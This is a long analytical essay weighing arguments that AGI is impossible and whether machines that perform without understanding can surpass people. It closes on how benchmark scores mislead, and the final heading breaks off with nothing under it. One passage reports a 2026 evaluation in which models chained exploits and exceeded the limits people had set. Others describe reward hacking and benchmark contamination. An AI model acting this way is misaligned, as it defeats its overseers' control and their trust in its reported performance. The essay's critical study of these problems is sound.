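They say that AGI is mathematically impossible, not just beyond present technology, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. Their model for this kind of obstacle is the halting problem, which shows that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

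Landgrebe and Smith require only an "adequate" model, though critics often take them to be demanding a perfect one. The philosopher Jonathan Simon quotes their definition in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024). A model is adequate if it meets the requirements its builders set, and it may depart from reality in ways that don't affect whether it meets them. Landgrebe and Smith also count as an AGI any machine that copes with the problems of human life about as well as people do. A model that let a machine do this would therefore be adequate, even if the machine handled many problems rather badly, as people do.

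### What makes a system complex

A complicated system need not be complex in their sense. A nuclear reactor has thousands of parts, but engineers can predict from equations what it will do, so Landgrebe and Smith call it a "logic system". If it gets out of control, it becomes a complex one. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, explains the seven marks of complexity that they list:

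- The system evolves. Its boundaries shift, and its elements come and go and may change in kind.
- Its elements play different roles, which can change, and they interact according to those roles. The proteins in a cell are like this, whereas for planets in Newton's physics only mass and motion matter.
- All four basic forces of physics typically act in it together.
- It is non-ergodic, so averages over its possible states don't predict its path.
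- It is driven, which means that a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- It depends on context. The line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving, and so does the range of states it can be in.
- It is chaotic, so a small difference at the start can become a large one later.

Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of these marks makes a system complex. Yet engineers manage well enough with some systems that have one. Three bodies that attract each other by gravity can move chaotically, and no general formula gives their paths, but Simon points out that NASA has brought home samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the solar system behaves very nearly like a logic system. But if some natural systems are close enough to logic systems and others aren't, we can't count marks to find out which ones we can model. We have to look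 at the particular system and the model's purpose.

Rapaport's related complaint is that they come close to *defining* complex systems as the ones nobody can model predictively. That definition makes it trivially true that nobody can model a complex system, but leaves open whether the brain is one.

Attempts to model small nervous systems support their argument. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped every connection between them. But they still couldn't model the worm's behaviour, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), written by an anonymous reviewer who was mostly unconvinced by the book.

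### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith rely mainly on non-ergodicity, which has an exact definition. Suppose a system moves from state to state by a fixed rule T that leaves the probability of every set of states unchanged. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T never leads into or out of has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the possible states don't divide into separate regions in which the system could spend its whole history.

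George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system the average of any measurement f along one long history equals its average over all possible states:

(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows.

Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it ten thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will ten thousand people who roll it once each. Taking one coin from a bag and tossing it repeatedly is non-ergodic if half the coins land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. If many people do this, about half of all their tosses will be heads, but each person will get heads about 90 or 10 per cent of the time.

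Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player gets about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

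Suppose everyone starts with £100. After two rounds, a quarter of the players have £225, half have £90 and a quarter have £36. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected average is about £13,150, but a player who has tossed 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 pence. A few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

The gamble shows the danger of relying on averages, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes can't be analysed mathematically, since we worked out what will happen to a typical player with a little arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say the example is too simple to generalise because real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble easy to analyse. Their argument therefore depends largely on whether human behaviour lacks such patterns, which is a different question from whether it is ergodic.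 Guerzhoy's reply to van Rooij and colleagues relied on human behaviour having many of them.

### From the gamble to machine learning

Landgrebe and Smith apply all this to machines through the theory of learning from examples. A learning program produces a function f, which takes an input x and returns a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ measures how bad the prediction is when the right answer is y. Engineers can calculate the average loss on the n examples they have, which is the empirical risk:

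R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

They would rather know the true risk, which is the expected loss on any case that might come up:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where x and y come from the distribution D.

Suppose a bank trains a program to spot fraud, and the program misjudges 200 of 10,000 past payments. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the empirical risk is 2 per cent. If the bank then gets a similar figure on fresh payments from the same distribution, it can be fairly confident that the true risk is also about 2 per cent. But fraudsters change their methods, partly because banks use programs like this one. Next year's payments will then come from a different distribution, a change called distribution shift, and the 2 per cent figure will no longer be a reliable estimate of the risk.

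Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so nobody can take an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces, and there will always be cases outside the training distribution. A small empirical risk therefore does not guarantee how the machine will perform in future.

The AI researcher Walid Saba finds this part of their case compelling. In a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Saba (2022) gives the example of self-driving cars. However much traffic data engineers collect to train the cars, large numbers of them on the road may change the traffic and make that data out of date.

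Distribution shift is a real problem, but it doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. Suppose engineers train a program on thousands of people tossing coins from the bag. It could learn that there are two kinds of coin, and after a few tosses it could usually tell which kind a new person has. The process is non-ergodic, but the new people's coins come from the same bag, so the distribution hasn't shifted. Conversely, a program trained on a fair die will face a distribution shift if someone swaps in a loaded one, although rolling either die is ergodic.

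The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that success is impossible. How badly the bank's program does next year depends on how much the new frauds resemble the old ones. It might fail completely or hardly at all, and learning theory can't be used to predict which. The bank can also retrain the program every week.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue that conversation is too varied to learn from data. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, they say it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. After a few exchanges, they point out, there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. But a learner needn't see every case if the cases have enough in common. There are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, also far more than the stars in the galaxy, and a child can learn to add any of them from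 a few dozen examples because the same procedure always works. The book came out a few months before ChatGPT, and it was soon hard to maintain that nobody could collect enough text to train a machine for ordinary conversation. Landgrebe and Smith still maintain it because, they say, chatbots only react to what users type and can't keep up a conversation that meets people's psychological needs.

### Two theoretical replies

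Two results, one from mathematics and one from physics, seem to show that a computer could do whatever a brain does. The mathematical result is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and a team led by Kurt Hornik proved in 1989. They showed that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error, however small, some neural network with a single hidden layer (a layer between its input and its output) stays within that margin everywhere on the range. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, then some network can approximate it as closely as we like.

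Landgrebe and Smith answer that such a network may exist without any training method ever finding it. They add that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded ranges, whereas natural systems are open and keep changing, so there may be no stable function to approximate.

They are right about training, and the theorem doesn't show whether engineers will succeed. The worry about stability is weaker. A person may respond differently to the same remark from one day to the next, but much of the difference comes from what has happened in between. If we count the person's history as part of the input, the function can stay the same while the response changes, and a human life contains only a finite amount of history. Simon thinks Landgrebe and Smith tend to treat the theorem as a limitation, as if it showed that networks can only fit curves, when being able to fit any curve is a remarkable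 achievement.

The reply from physics goes back to 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that an idealised computer, the Turing machine, can compute anything a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense Deutsch intended, so he described a quantum computer that could.

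The brain is a finite physical system, and quantum mechanics gives a formula for how the state of a closed system changes over time. So a quantum computer could in principle simulate a brain as closely as we like. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer cites this as a reason to regard the whole question as open.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that physics provides only incomplete models of nature. They also say that the simulation would be useless without H and the initial state. For a brain, that means measuring roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they constantly exchange energy and information. Even an exact simulation of one brain, they say, would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict what an open environment will do.

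The measurement problem is a strong practical objection, since nobody knows how to record the state of a living brain in that detail. The complaint about a single history seems to miss the point, because each of us is a single history too, and none of us can predict what an open environment will do. If someone simulated a brain exactly, the simulation would respond to new situations as well as the original, and that would be enough for human-level intelligence.

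### Impossible, or only out of reach?

In reply to Deutsch's principle, Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can get the necessary models and measurements of a complex system, which they call an "in-practice unobtainability". They don't claim that the system's workings would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. Yet in the same essay they call AGI mathematically impossible. If the obstacle is that people can't obtain a model, AGI is impossible in practice, not in principle.

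This is close to what Rapaport had already said about the book. He distinguishes an "epistemic" *cannot*, meaning that we know of no method, from a "logical" *cannot*, meaning that there could be no method. Establishing the logical kind requires a proof like the one for the halting problem, which derives a contradiction from the assumption that a method exists. Landgrebe and Smith cite that proof as an example of what they mean by impossible, but offer nothing like it for complex systems. Many of their own statements leave room for a future method, such as the claim that no "existing form of mathematics" can model the nervous system.

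They discuss whether new mathematics might help. They say it would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists as good as Werner Heisenberg and Richard Feynman concluded it would never come. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. Saba makes the same point, remarking that "never" is a very long time.

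In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith write that they don't think *the human mind* can create the mathematics required, even with the help of human-designed learning algorithms. This may be true, but it is a judgement about people's abilities and doesn't follow from any theorem. It is also less reassuring than it was in 2022, because machines are now finding some mathematical proofs.

Saba's other objection is that people can build systems they can't model. A Lisp program can rewrite itself while it runs, and no general method can predict what such programs do, but an ordinary computer can run them. Outside computing, engineers built useful steam engines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics. Similarly, engineers who build language models have to run experiments to find out what the finished model can do.

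Landgrebe and Smith would say that a language model is still a mathematical model, because the trained network is one very long equation. That is true, but it makes their argument harder to defend. If any function that a computer runs counts as a model, then no person needs to have been able to write the model down, or to use it to predict what the machine will do next. Engineers only have to find the function, which they do by training.

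They also hold that a computer, being a logic system, can never be complex. Simon replies in his review that some programs seem to have most of the seven marks. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules, and the patterns they form can be so intricate that the only way to see what will happen is to run the program. A neural network in training changes constantly, can get stuck in one region of its possible states, and may be chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith respond that such programs only mimic part of what a complex system produces.

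Astral Codex Ten's reviewer suggests that the complexity of intelligent systems may not prevent us from building them, since we often build things we don't understand, but may make it impossible to prove that they are safe. On this reading, the book's arguments give us more reason to fear AI, despite its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

### Does a machine have to copy the brain?

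Even if nobody can ever model the brain, machines may be able to match what it does by other means. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that people can't reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this, which is why their argument includes the premise that reproducing the human system is the only way. In the essay, they support this premise with evidence from medicine. Even a partial malfunction of the brain, such as during intoxication, impairs its performance, so they infer that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system. But this shows only that a brain needs its parts, just as a bird needs its feathers to fly even though aeroplanes fly without them.

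They also hold that machines beat people only in narrow settings. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but Go has fixed rules and a small, closed world. They argue that because AlphaGo can't solve new kinds of problems, it isn't intelligent. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they say that machines can at best partially emulate the mind, much as a forecast reproduces only part of what the weather does.

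The comparison with weather forecasting is a good one, but it doesn't clearly support the argument. A forecast is useful if it is right about the rain, even though it leaves out most of what the air is doing. Rapaport borrows a similar example from the physicist Frank Wilczek. The pilot of a hot-air balloon is better off not knowing where every atom of the gas is, because most of that information would only be a distraction. A partial model of the mind might likewise leave out much that doesn't affect how well a machine solves problems.

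Simon distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. Nobody can predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. If brains are chaotic, perhaps no computer could reproduce *your* brain and make every choice you would make. That would be a problem for people who hope to live on as software, but AGI requires only *some* system with human-level intelligence, which need not closely resemble a human's. In his longer paper, Simon compares AGI to the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but were still good for making music.

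Rapaport adds that a machine that missed puns and responded badly in an emergency would fall short of AGI by Landgrebe and Smith's standard, but "might still 'rule the world'". So even a sound argument against AGI wouldn't quite establish the claim in their title.

### How do people manage?

People also learn from a limited sample of the past. An experienced surgeon has operated on a few thousand patients, and the next one will differ from all of them. Evolution shaped the surgeon's brain too, but only through past environments. If no sample of the past can prepare a machine for a changing world, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain how such a sample can prepare people.

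In the essay they say that although nobody can model complex non-ergodic processes, the brain can respond to them adequately "without any preparation", and "That is what we call intelligence". This names the ability but doesn't explain how the brain does it. "Without any preparation" is also an exaggeration, since the surgeon had years of preparation.

The book explains more about language. According to the passage Rapaport cites, people understand each other because they share linguistic abilities and background knowledge, because language narrows down what a speaker could mean, and because each speaker has intentions. A machine could learn much of the shared knowledge from text, and the constraints of language would help it too. On the remaining factor, intentions, Landgrebe and Smith say that machines will never have a will because nobody can model one mathematically, but this restates,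 for one part of the mind, the conclusion they were meant to be arguing for.

The essay also mentions practical intelligence, the know-how that guides most of what we do without our being aware of it. Landgrebe and Smith believe that no training data for it could ever exist. But cameras and sensors can record people riding a bicycle, even though nobody can write down how to do it, and a robot can learn by practising, as people do.

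Simon doubts that being complex is enough to let the brain cope with complex surroundings. A hurricane is complex and chaotic too, he points out, but it doesn't survive for long. He thinks a brain has to harness its complexity, and that computation is the best account anyone has of how it might do that.

Simon also questions how well we cope. People don't know whether it will rain a month from now, so they pack both an umbrella and sun cream. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. We don't cope if coping means doing as well as we would with adequate models of the weather and the market. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, computers can use those too. Simon attributes the opposing argument, that people cope in a way no computer could, to a 2021 paper by Landgrebe and Smith. They reply that the argument as he states it isn't theirs and agree that it is flawed. Their own view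 is that evolution has equipped us to cope with endless variety.

Evolution has no doubt prepared our brains for new situations, but it could do this only if those situations have something in common with old ones. A machine might learn the same patterns, and without such patterns our brains would cope no better than a computer. Landgrebe and Smith could say that brains can pick up patterns that machines can't, and people do learn to talk from far less language than engineers use to train a language model. But that would be a claim about what learning methods can achieve, and researchers would have to test it by building better ones, since mathematics alone wouldn't settle it.

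Landgrebe and Smith make one testable prediction, which is that machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long paragraph a user types is a new sequence, and so is the proof of a new theorem. They could reply, as they did about Go, that mathematics has fixed rules and that the real difficulty is the open world, where the rules change. In that case, the relevant test is whether a machine can do an unfamiliar job, for people whose needs keep changing, about as well as a person who is also new to it.

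## Whether a machine that outperforms people but does not understand has surpassed them

If a machine passed that test and learned unfamiliar jobs faster and better than any human newcomer, many sceptics would still deny that it had surpassed us, because they think it would not understand what it was doing. Gardels, in *AI Makes Us*, accepts that machines can outperform people in many tasks but adds that they "literally do not understand what they are doing".

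Performance is what a machine gets done, and an observer can measure it without knowing how the machine works. Understanding is harder to define, partly because the word covers both a set of abilities and an experience. A student who understands long division can explain why it works, use it on a new problem and spot a mistake in someone else's working. Teachers test for these abilities, so a machine that acquired them would be performing better. The experience is the sense of seeing why something is so, which no exam detects directly. Surpassing people means doing tasks better than they do, so only the abilities count towards it, but much of the case that machines will never surpass us is about the experience.

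### Can a machine originate anything?

Ada Lovelace published an early objection of this kind in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him. He thought the objection depended on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

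A decade later, a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, provided a good example to argue about. It scored positions by adding up features such as the number of pieces on each side, each multiplied by a weight, and it adjusted the weights based on the games it played. In *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. His program came to beat him, although experienced players thought its main weakness was that it had no "deep objective", according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*.

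Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), used the checkers program to dispute the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) said that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training such a program was markedly better than its programmer, and so was no longer completely under his control. He said machines could "transcend man in the performance of tasks" without being more intelligent than people, and worked so fast that people might understand what a machine had done only when it was too late to matter. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it.

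Samuel answered in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer chose. He said that anyone who disagrees must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

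In one sense Samuel was right. The program's moves followed from its code and its past games, just as theorems follow from axioms. But he gave it a method of learning, and it became a better player than he was, so he can't have put in all of its skill himself. Samuel also concedes most of what worried Wiener when he allows for "subsidiary intentions", since the factory owner did intend to make bottles. And many people accept something close to Samuel's second alternative. They think that human decisions are physical processes in the brain, and still believe that people make decisions.

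Samuel denied that machines had a will, but he didn't infer from this that they would stay behind us. In comments he drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still called Wiener's later fears an "almost paranoid obsession". Yet he pointed out that Wiener had been calm about automation in 1952 only because he thought computers were far too simple to compete with the brain. Samuel now expected computers to enter many of the fields Wiener had thought closed to them.

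People still make Lovelace's objection. In Woodward's *This idea must die*, Anna Korhonen, a professor of natural language processing at Cambridge, says that ChatGPT can write poetry and pass exams but "is only repeating back knowledge that already exists". A system that proves a theorem nobody had proved before cannot be only repeating existing knowledge. Korhonen avoids saying that machines will never outsmart people, and puts more weight on the point that they show no hint of consciousness.

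### Dreyfus on skill, common sense and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made claims about performance, so we can check them. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he argued that people handle information in ways that no digital computer could.

One of Dreyfus's examples is a chess player who notices, without checking every piece in turn, that an opponent's rook is undefended. The player "zeroes in" on the part of the board that looks promising, while the rest stays on the fringe of his awareness, and only then starts "counting out" possible moves. The evidence Dreyfus cites suggests that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move. A computer can only count out, and the number of positions grows exponentially.

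Common sense raises a similar difficulty. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, its jockey and its past races. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and there is no end to the facts that might matter. A machine that checked them all would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Dreyfus thought language posed a circular problem for computers, because the meaning of each word depends on its context, which is made of other words. People avoid this problem by leaving a word slightly vague until they need to be more exact, but he thought a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any.

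Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could make only limited progress at chess and Go, and none at translating natural languages or recognising varied and distorted patterns. The computer scientist Seymour Papert wrote a long, angry reply. One of his complaints, in Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, is that Dreyfus couldn't imagine how an algorithm would do something and took this as a reason to believe that no algorithm could.

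Machines have since overcome all four of these doubts, but not all by the same method:

- **Chess.** IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 mostly by counting out, at about 200 million positions a second. It had little that resembled zeroing in, and it turned out not to need it.
- **Go.** There are too many possible moves for that approach. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a neural network to pick out promising moves and a search program to explore where they led. This is close to Dreyfus's own description of a human player.
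- **Varied patterns.** Programmers stopped trying to list the features that make a picture a picture of a dog. Neural networks, such as the one that learned ImageNet, did much better by learning the features from examples.
- **Translation.** The networks that engineers have used since 2017 turn each word into a list of numbers and then revise all the lists several times, each in the light of the others. No word has to have a settled meaning first, so the circle does no harm.

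Dreyfus was right that nobody would capture skills like translation by writing down rules, as leading researchers were then trying to do. But he wrongly thought that a digital computer could only follow such rules. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether engineers could design a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus held that such a machine could not be a digital computer. A neural network is roughly the machine Shannon had in mind, and it runs on digital chips.

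In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus put more weight on the body. He argued that much of our common sense comes from having a body with needs and growing up among other people, rather than from a store of facts. We know what a chair is for because we get tired and our knees bend. Language models have never been tired, but they answer questions about chairs and tired legs well because people have written so much about both. So a machine doesn't seem to need a body to show common sense in conversation. It does need one to tie a shoelace, which is a robotics problem. The remaining part of Dreyfus's argument is a claim about experience, that a machine without a body doesn't know what being tired is like.

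### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle treated experience, or something close to it, as the whole issue. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes and passes them back. The rulebook makes his answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them.

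Searle then argued as follows:

1. A computer running a program does only what the man in the room does, which is to manipulate symbols by their shape.
2. The man could follow any such program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce understanding.

The best-known response is the systems reply. The man is only one part of the room, and nobody expects a single part of a brain to understand Chinese either. Perhaps the whole system, including the rulebook and the boxes, understands it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, throw away the boxes, leave the room and do the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

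This doesn't settle the matter. Suppose we ask the man in English what he likes to eat and he says hamburgers, but when we ask in Chinese he answers dumplings. He can't tell us what he has just said. Arguably, his head now contains a second set of beliefs and preferences that he has no access to, in which case his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about them. Our confidence that there is nobody else there may also depend on picturing a man with a manageable book. A language model that uses 100 billion adjustable numbers for each piece of text does about 200 billion steps of arithmetic to produce a single word or part of one. A man doing one step a second would need more than 6,000 years, so it is hard to know what to expect of such a process by imagining it.

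According to the robot reply, the symbols lack meaning because the room has no contact with the things they stand for. If engineers put the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, its symbol for "dumpling" would be connected with dumplings. Searle replied that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room, and the man wouldn't know where they came from. But the robot reply is about whether the robot understands, and Searle's response again relies on what the man knows. If the systems reply is right, the man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot lacks understanding.

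Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle was right, but his assumption of perfect performance matters more to the question of surpassing. The Chinese room answers as well as a native speaker, and his argument would be the same if the room answered better than any scholar in China. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people at anything.

Searle later used the argument as reassurance. Reviewing books on AI for *The New York Review of Books* in 2014, he argued that computers have no beliefs or desires, so it makes no sense to fear that superintelligent ones will be motivated to destroy us. But harm doesn't require a motive. A chess program doesn't want to win, on Searle's view, but it still beats us, and Wiener's factory could likewise ruin its owner without wanting to.

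### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to calling these machines "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she says the word means "human, but more so". Superman is superhuman because he is strong and also loves, grieves and hopes as we do, only more intensely. Cheetahs and aeroplanes are faster than any runner, but nobody calls them superhuman. In her view, a machine with no feelings and no sense of its place in the world is a different kind of thing from us, however well it does on some measure. In an interview with Nautilus, she compares AI to a mirror, which shows you a face although there is no second face behind the glass.

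At a conference in September 2023, Vallor put this to Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio replied, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" That doesn't really answer her. Vallor allows that the brain may carry out some kind of computation. Even if it does, it may do a great deal that present AI systems don't.

Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and Vallor asks whether everything a person does is a task. Playing with your child isn't a problem with a solution, and someone who tries to do it as efficiently as possible has missed the point. It is hard to say what surpassing us would mean for that part of life. Vallor fears that if we define intelligence by tasks, and then by the tasks employers pay for, as OpenAI's charter does for AGI, we will come to think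 of ourselves as slow and inefficient machines.

These are reasons to choose a different word. If Bengio always wrote "a system that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks" instead, his warning about losing control would be the same. Vallor agrees with the part of that warning about present dangers. She thinks that building powerful and unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence is dangerous, and that governments urgently need to control these systems better.

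### Is replacement a category error?

Fenoglio (2026) goes further in *Asymmetric Communication* and argues that the idea of AI replacing human intelligence is a category error. The term comes from Gilbert Ryle, whose example was a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, mistaking it for another building of the same kind.

Fenoglio's argument starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. A doctor who tells you that a mole is harmless commits herself to that claim. You can ask for her reasons, and if she was careless, you can complain and a regulator can punish her. A chatbot may produce the same sentence, but it commits itself to nothing. People decide whether its answer is correct and are responsible for the consequences, and the sentence counts for something only if they take it up. Fenoglio calls this asymmetric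 communication. On this view, intelligence in the full sense belongs to those who take part in giving reasons and answering for them, so a machine that produces good sentences isn't a rival to them.

Fenoglio says that this asymmetry holds however capable the machine becomes. If so, new results can't refute the argument, but we also can't use it to predict any. The asymmetry would hold even if machines did all our work and ran all our institutions. Fenoglio compares AI to the car, which took over much of what horses did without reproducing a horse. But there were far fewer horses afterwards, so the comparison is less reassuring about whether machines will replace us.

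Fenoglio discusses an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, pursuing a narrow goal in an evaluation, chained together unforeseen exploits and exceeded the limits people had set. Fenoglio denies that this was an agent escaping control, because the models were optimising a goal that people had given them and people remained accountable for the result. But Fenoglio concedes that such systems can outrun human control in real time. People can therefore be accountable for harm that they were unable to stop.

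People also may not always hold the position Fenoglio describes. A company isn't a human being, but it can sign contracts and a court can fine it, because we have given it that standing. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do the same for artificial systems. If they did, people would have given machines a place in the practice without the machines themselves changing.

### A proof that nobody experienced finding

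If an AI system proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, but it had no conscious experience and didn't know it had succeeded, whom would it have surpassed, and in what? Whether the AI systems that have proved real conjectures experienced anything is a separate question.

A machine that finds a proof mathematicians have looked for without success has surpassed them at finding that proof. This is true even if the machine experiences nothing, because we don't require people to experience working out their ideas either. Henri Poincaré said that one of his best ideas came to him as he stepped onto a bus, while he was thinking about something else. He didn't experience working it out, but nobody denies that he found it.

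The system may not have surpassed people in understanding the proof, if understanding means having the abilities that go with it. We could test this by asking it to explain the main idea to a student, say which other problems the method might solve, or find an error that someone has introduced into the proof. These abilities matter a great deal to mathematics, and people would still be ahead in them if the system did all this worse than a good mathematician, but behind if it did better.

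A follower of Lovelace would say that the system has surpassed nobody, because the achievement belongs to the engineers. The engineers deserve credit for building it, but they couldn't have proved the conjecture themselves, just as Samuel couldn't have played checkers as well as his program. If a mathematician guided the system, the two together did better than other mathematicians, and the machine's share of the achievement depends on how much guidance it needed.

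A machine that outperforms people without understanding has not surpassed them in the joy of discovery, because it was not competing in that. People who do mathematics for that joy can still have it, although some may find it isn't the same once they can look up the answer.

### Work and power

An employer who needs a contract translated pays for the translation. Whether the translator understood it matters only if a lack of understanding leads to mistakes, which would show up in performance. So even if the arguments of Lovelace, Searle and Vallor are correct, a machine could still replace a translator. Dreyfus's argument that machines couldn't do the work would have ruled this out, but he was wrong about translation.

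Some jobs are different because the customer is paying for a person. Most people want a friend at their bedside who cares about them, and would feel cheated by a perfect imitation. Accountability, which Fenoglio raises, may also protect some jobs, since the law can require a human to sign the diagnosis or the verdict. But if that person signs whatever the machine recommends, the machine is doing the work, even though the person keeps the job title and takes the blame.

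Power doesn't depend on understanding either. A government can hand decisions to a system that doesn't understand them, and Wiener's warning about speed applies whether or not the machine understands what it is doing.

The arguments do rule out some inferences. A high score doesn't show that a machine has an inner life, and a company can't escape blame by saying that its software made the decision. If Searle is right, successors that merely ran programs could take over our work and our power, and outlast us, without understanding anything. That would make replacement much worse, though no less likely.

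## What AI systems have done, and what test scores can show

If machines can perform well without understanding anything, whether they have surpassed us depends on how well they perform. Researchers usually measure performance with benchmarks, and by late 2026 AI systems had nearly solved many that were hard for them in 2025. In their October 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith attribute the rising scores mostly to developers getting better at raising them.

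### How to score well without the ability

A language model can score well on a benchmark because it has already seen the questions. Engineers train models on text from all over the web, which often includes benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which Deng and colleagues hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and asked models to fill it in, which some commercial models could do. Knowing the subject would not help a model reproduce the particular wrong answer an examiner had written, so these models had probably seen the questions before. Researchers can rarely rule out contamination. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method detects it reliably.

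Scores can also mislead when no test questions have leaked. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. For example, a spelling test of 100 words is no longer a fair sample of a child's spelling if the teacher has taught those particular words.

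Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. If a company enters ten equally good versions, and luck typically moves each rating up or down by 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. Developers sometimes use another AI model to mark answers instead of human voters, but Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that these models give higher marks to long answers with citations and neat formatting, whether or not the content is right.

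Reiter (2025), in *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, treats contamination as one case of a deeper problem, that models can pass a test in ways that don't predict how useful they will be. Another case is reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the marking program without doing the task. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) adds that a good result in the bar exam predicts that a student will make a competent lawyer because, in people, the knowledge needed to pass usually comes with the other abilities the job requires, but in machines it may not. A pocket calculator can multiply eight-digit numbers instantly without being good at other mathematics, though a person who could do this probably would be.

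### OpenAI's audit of a programming test

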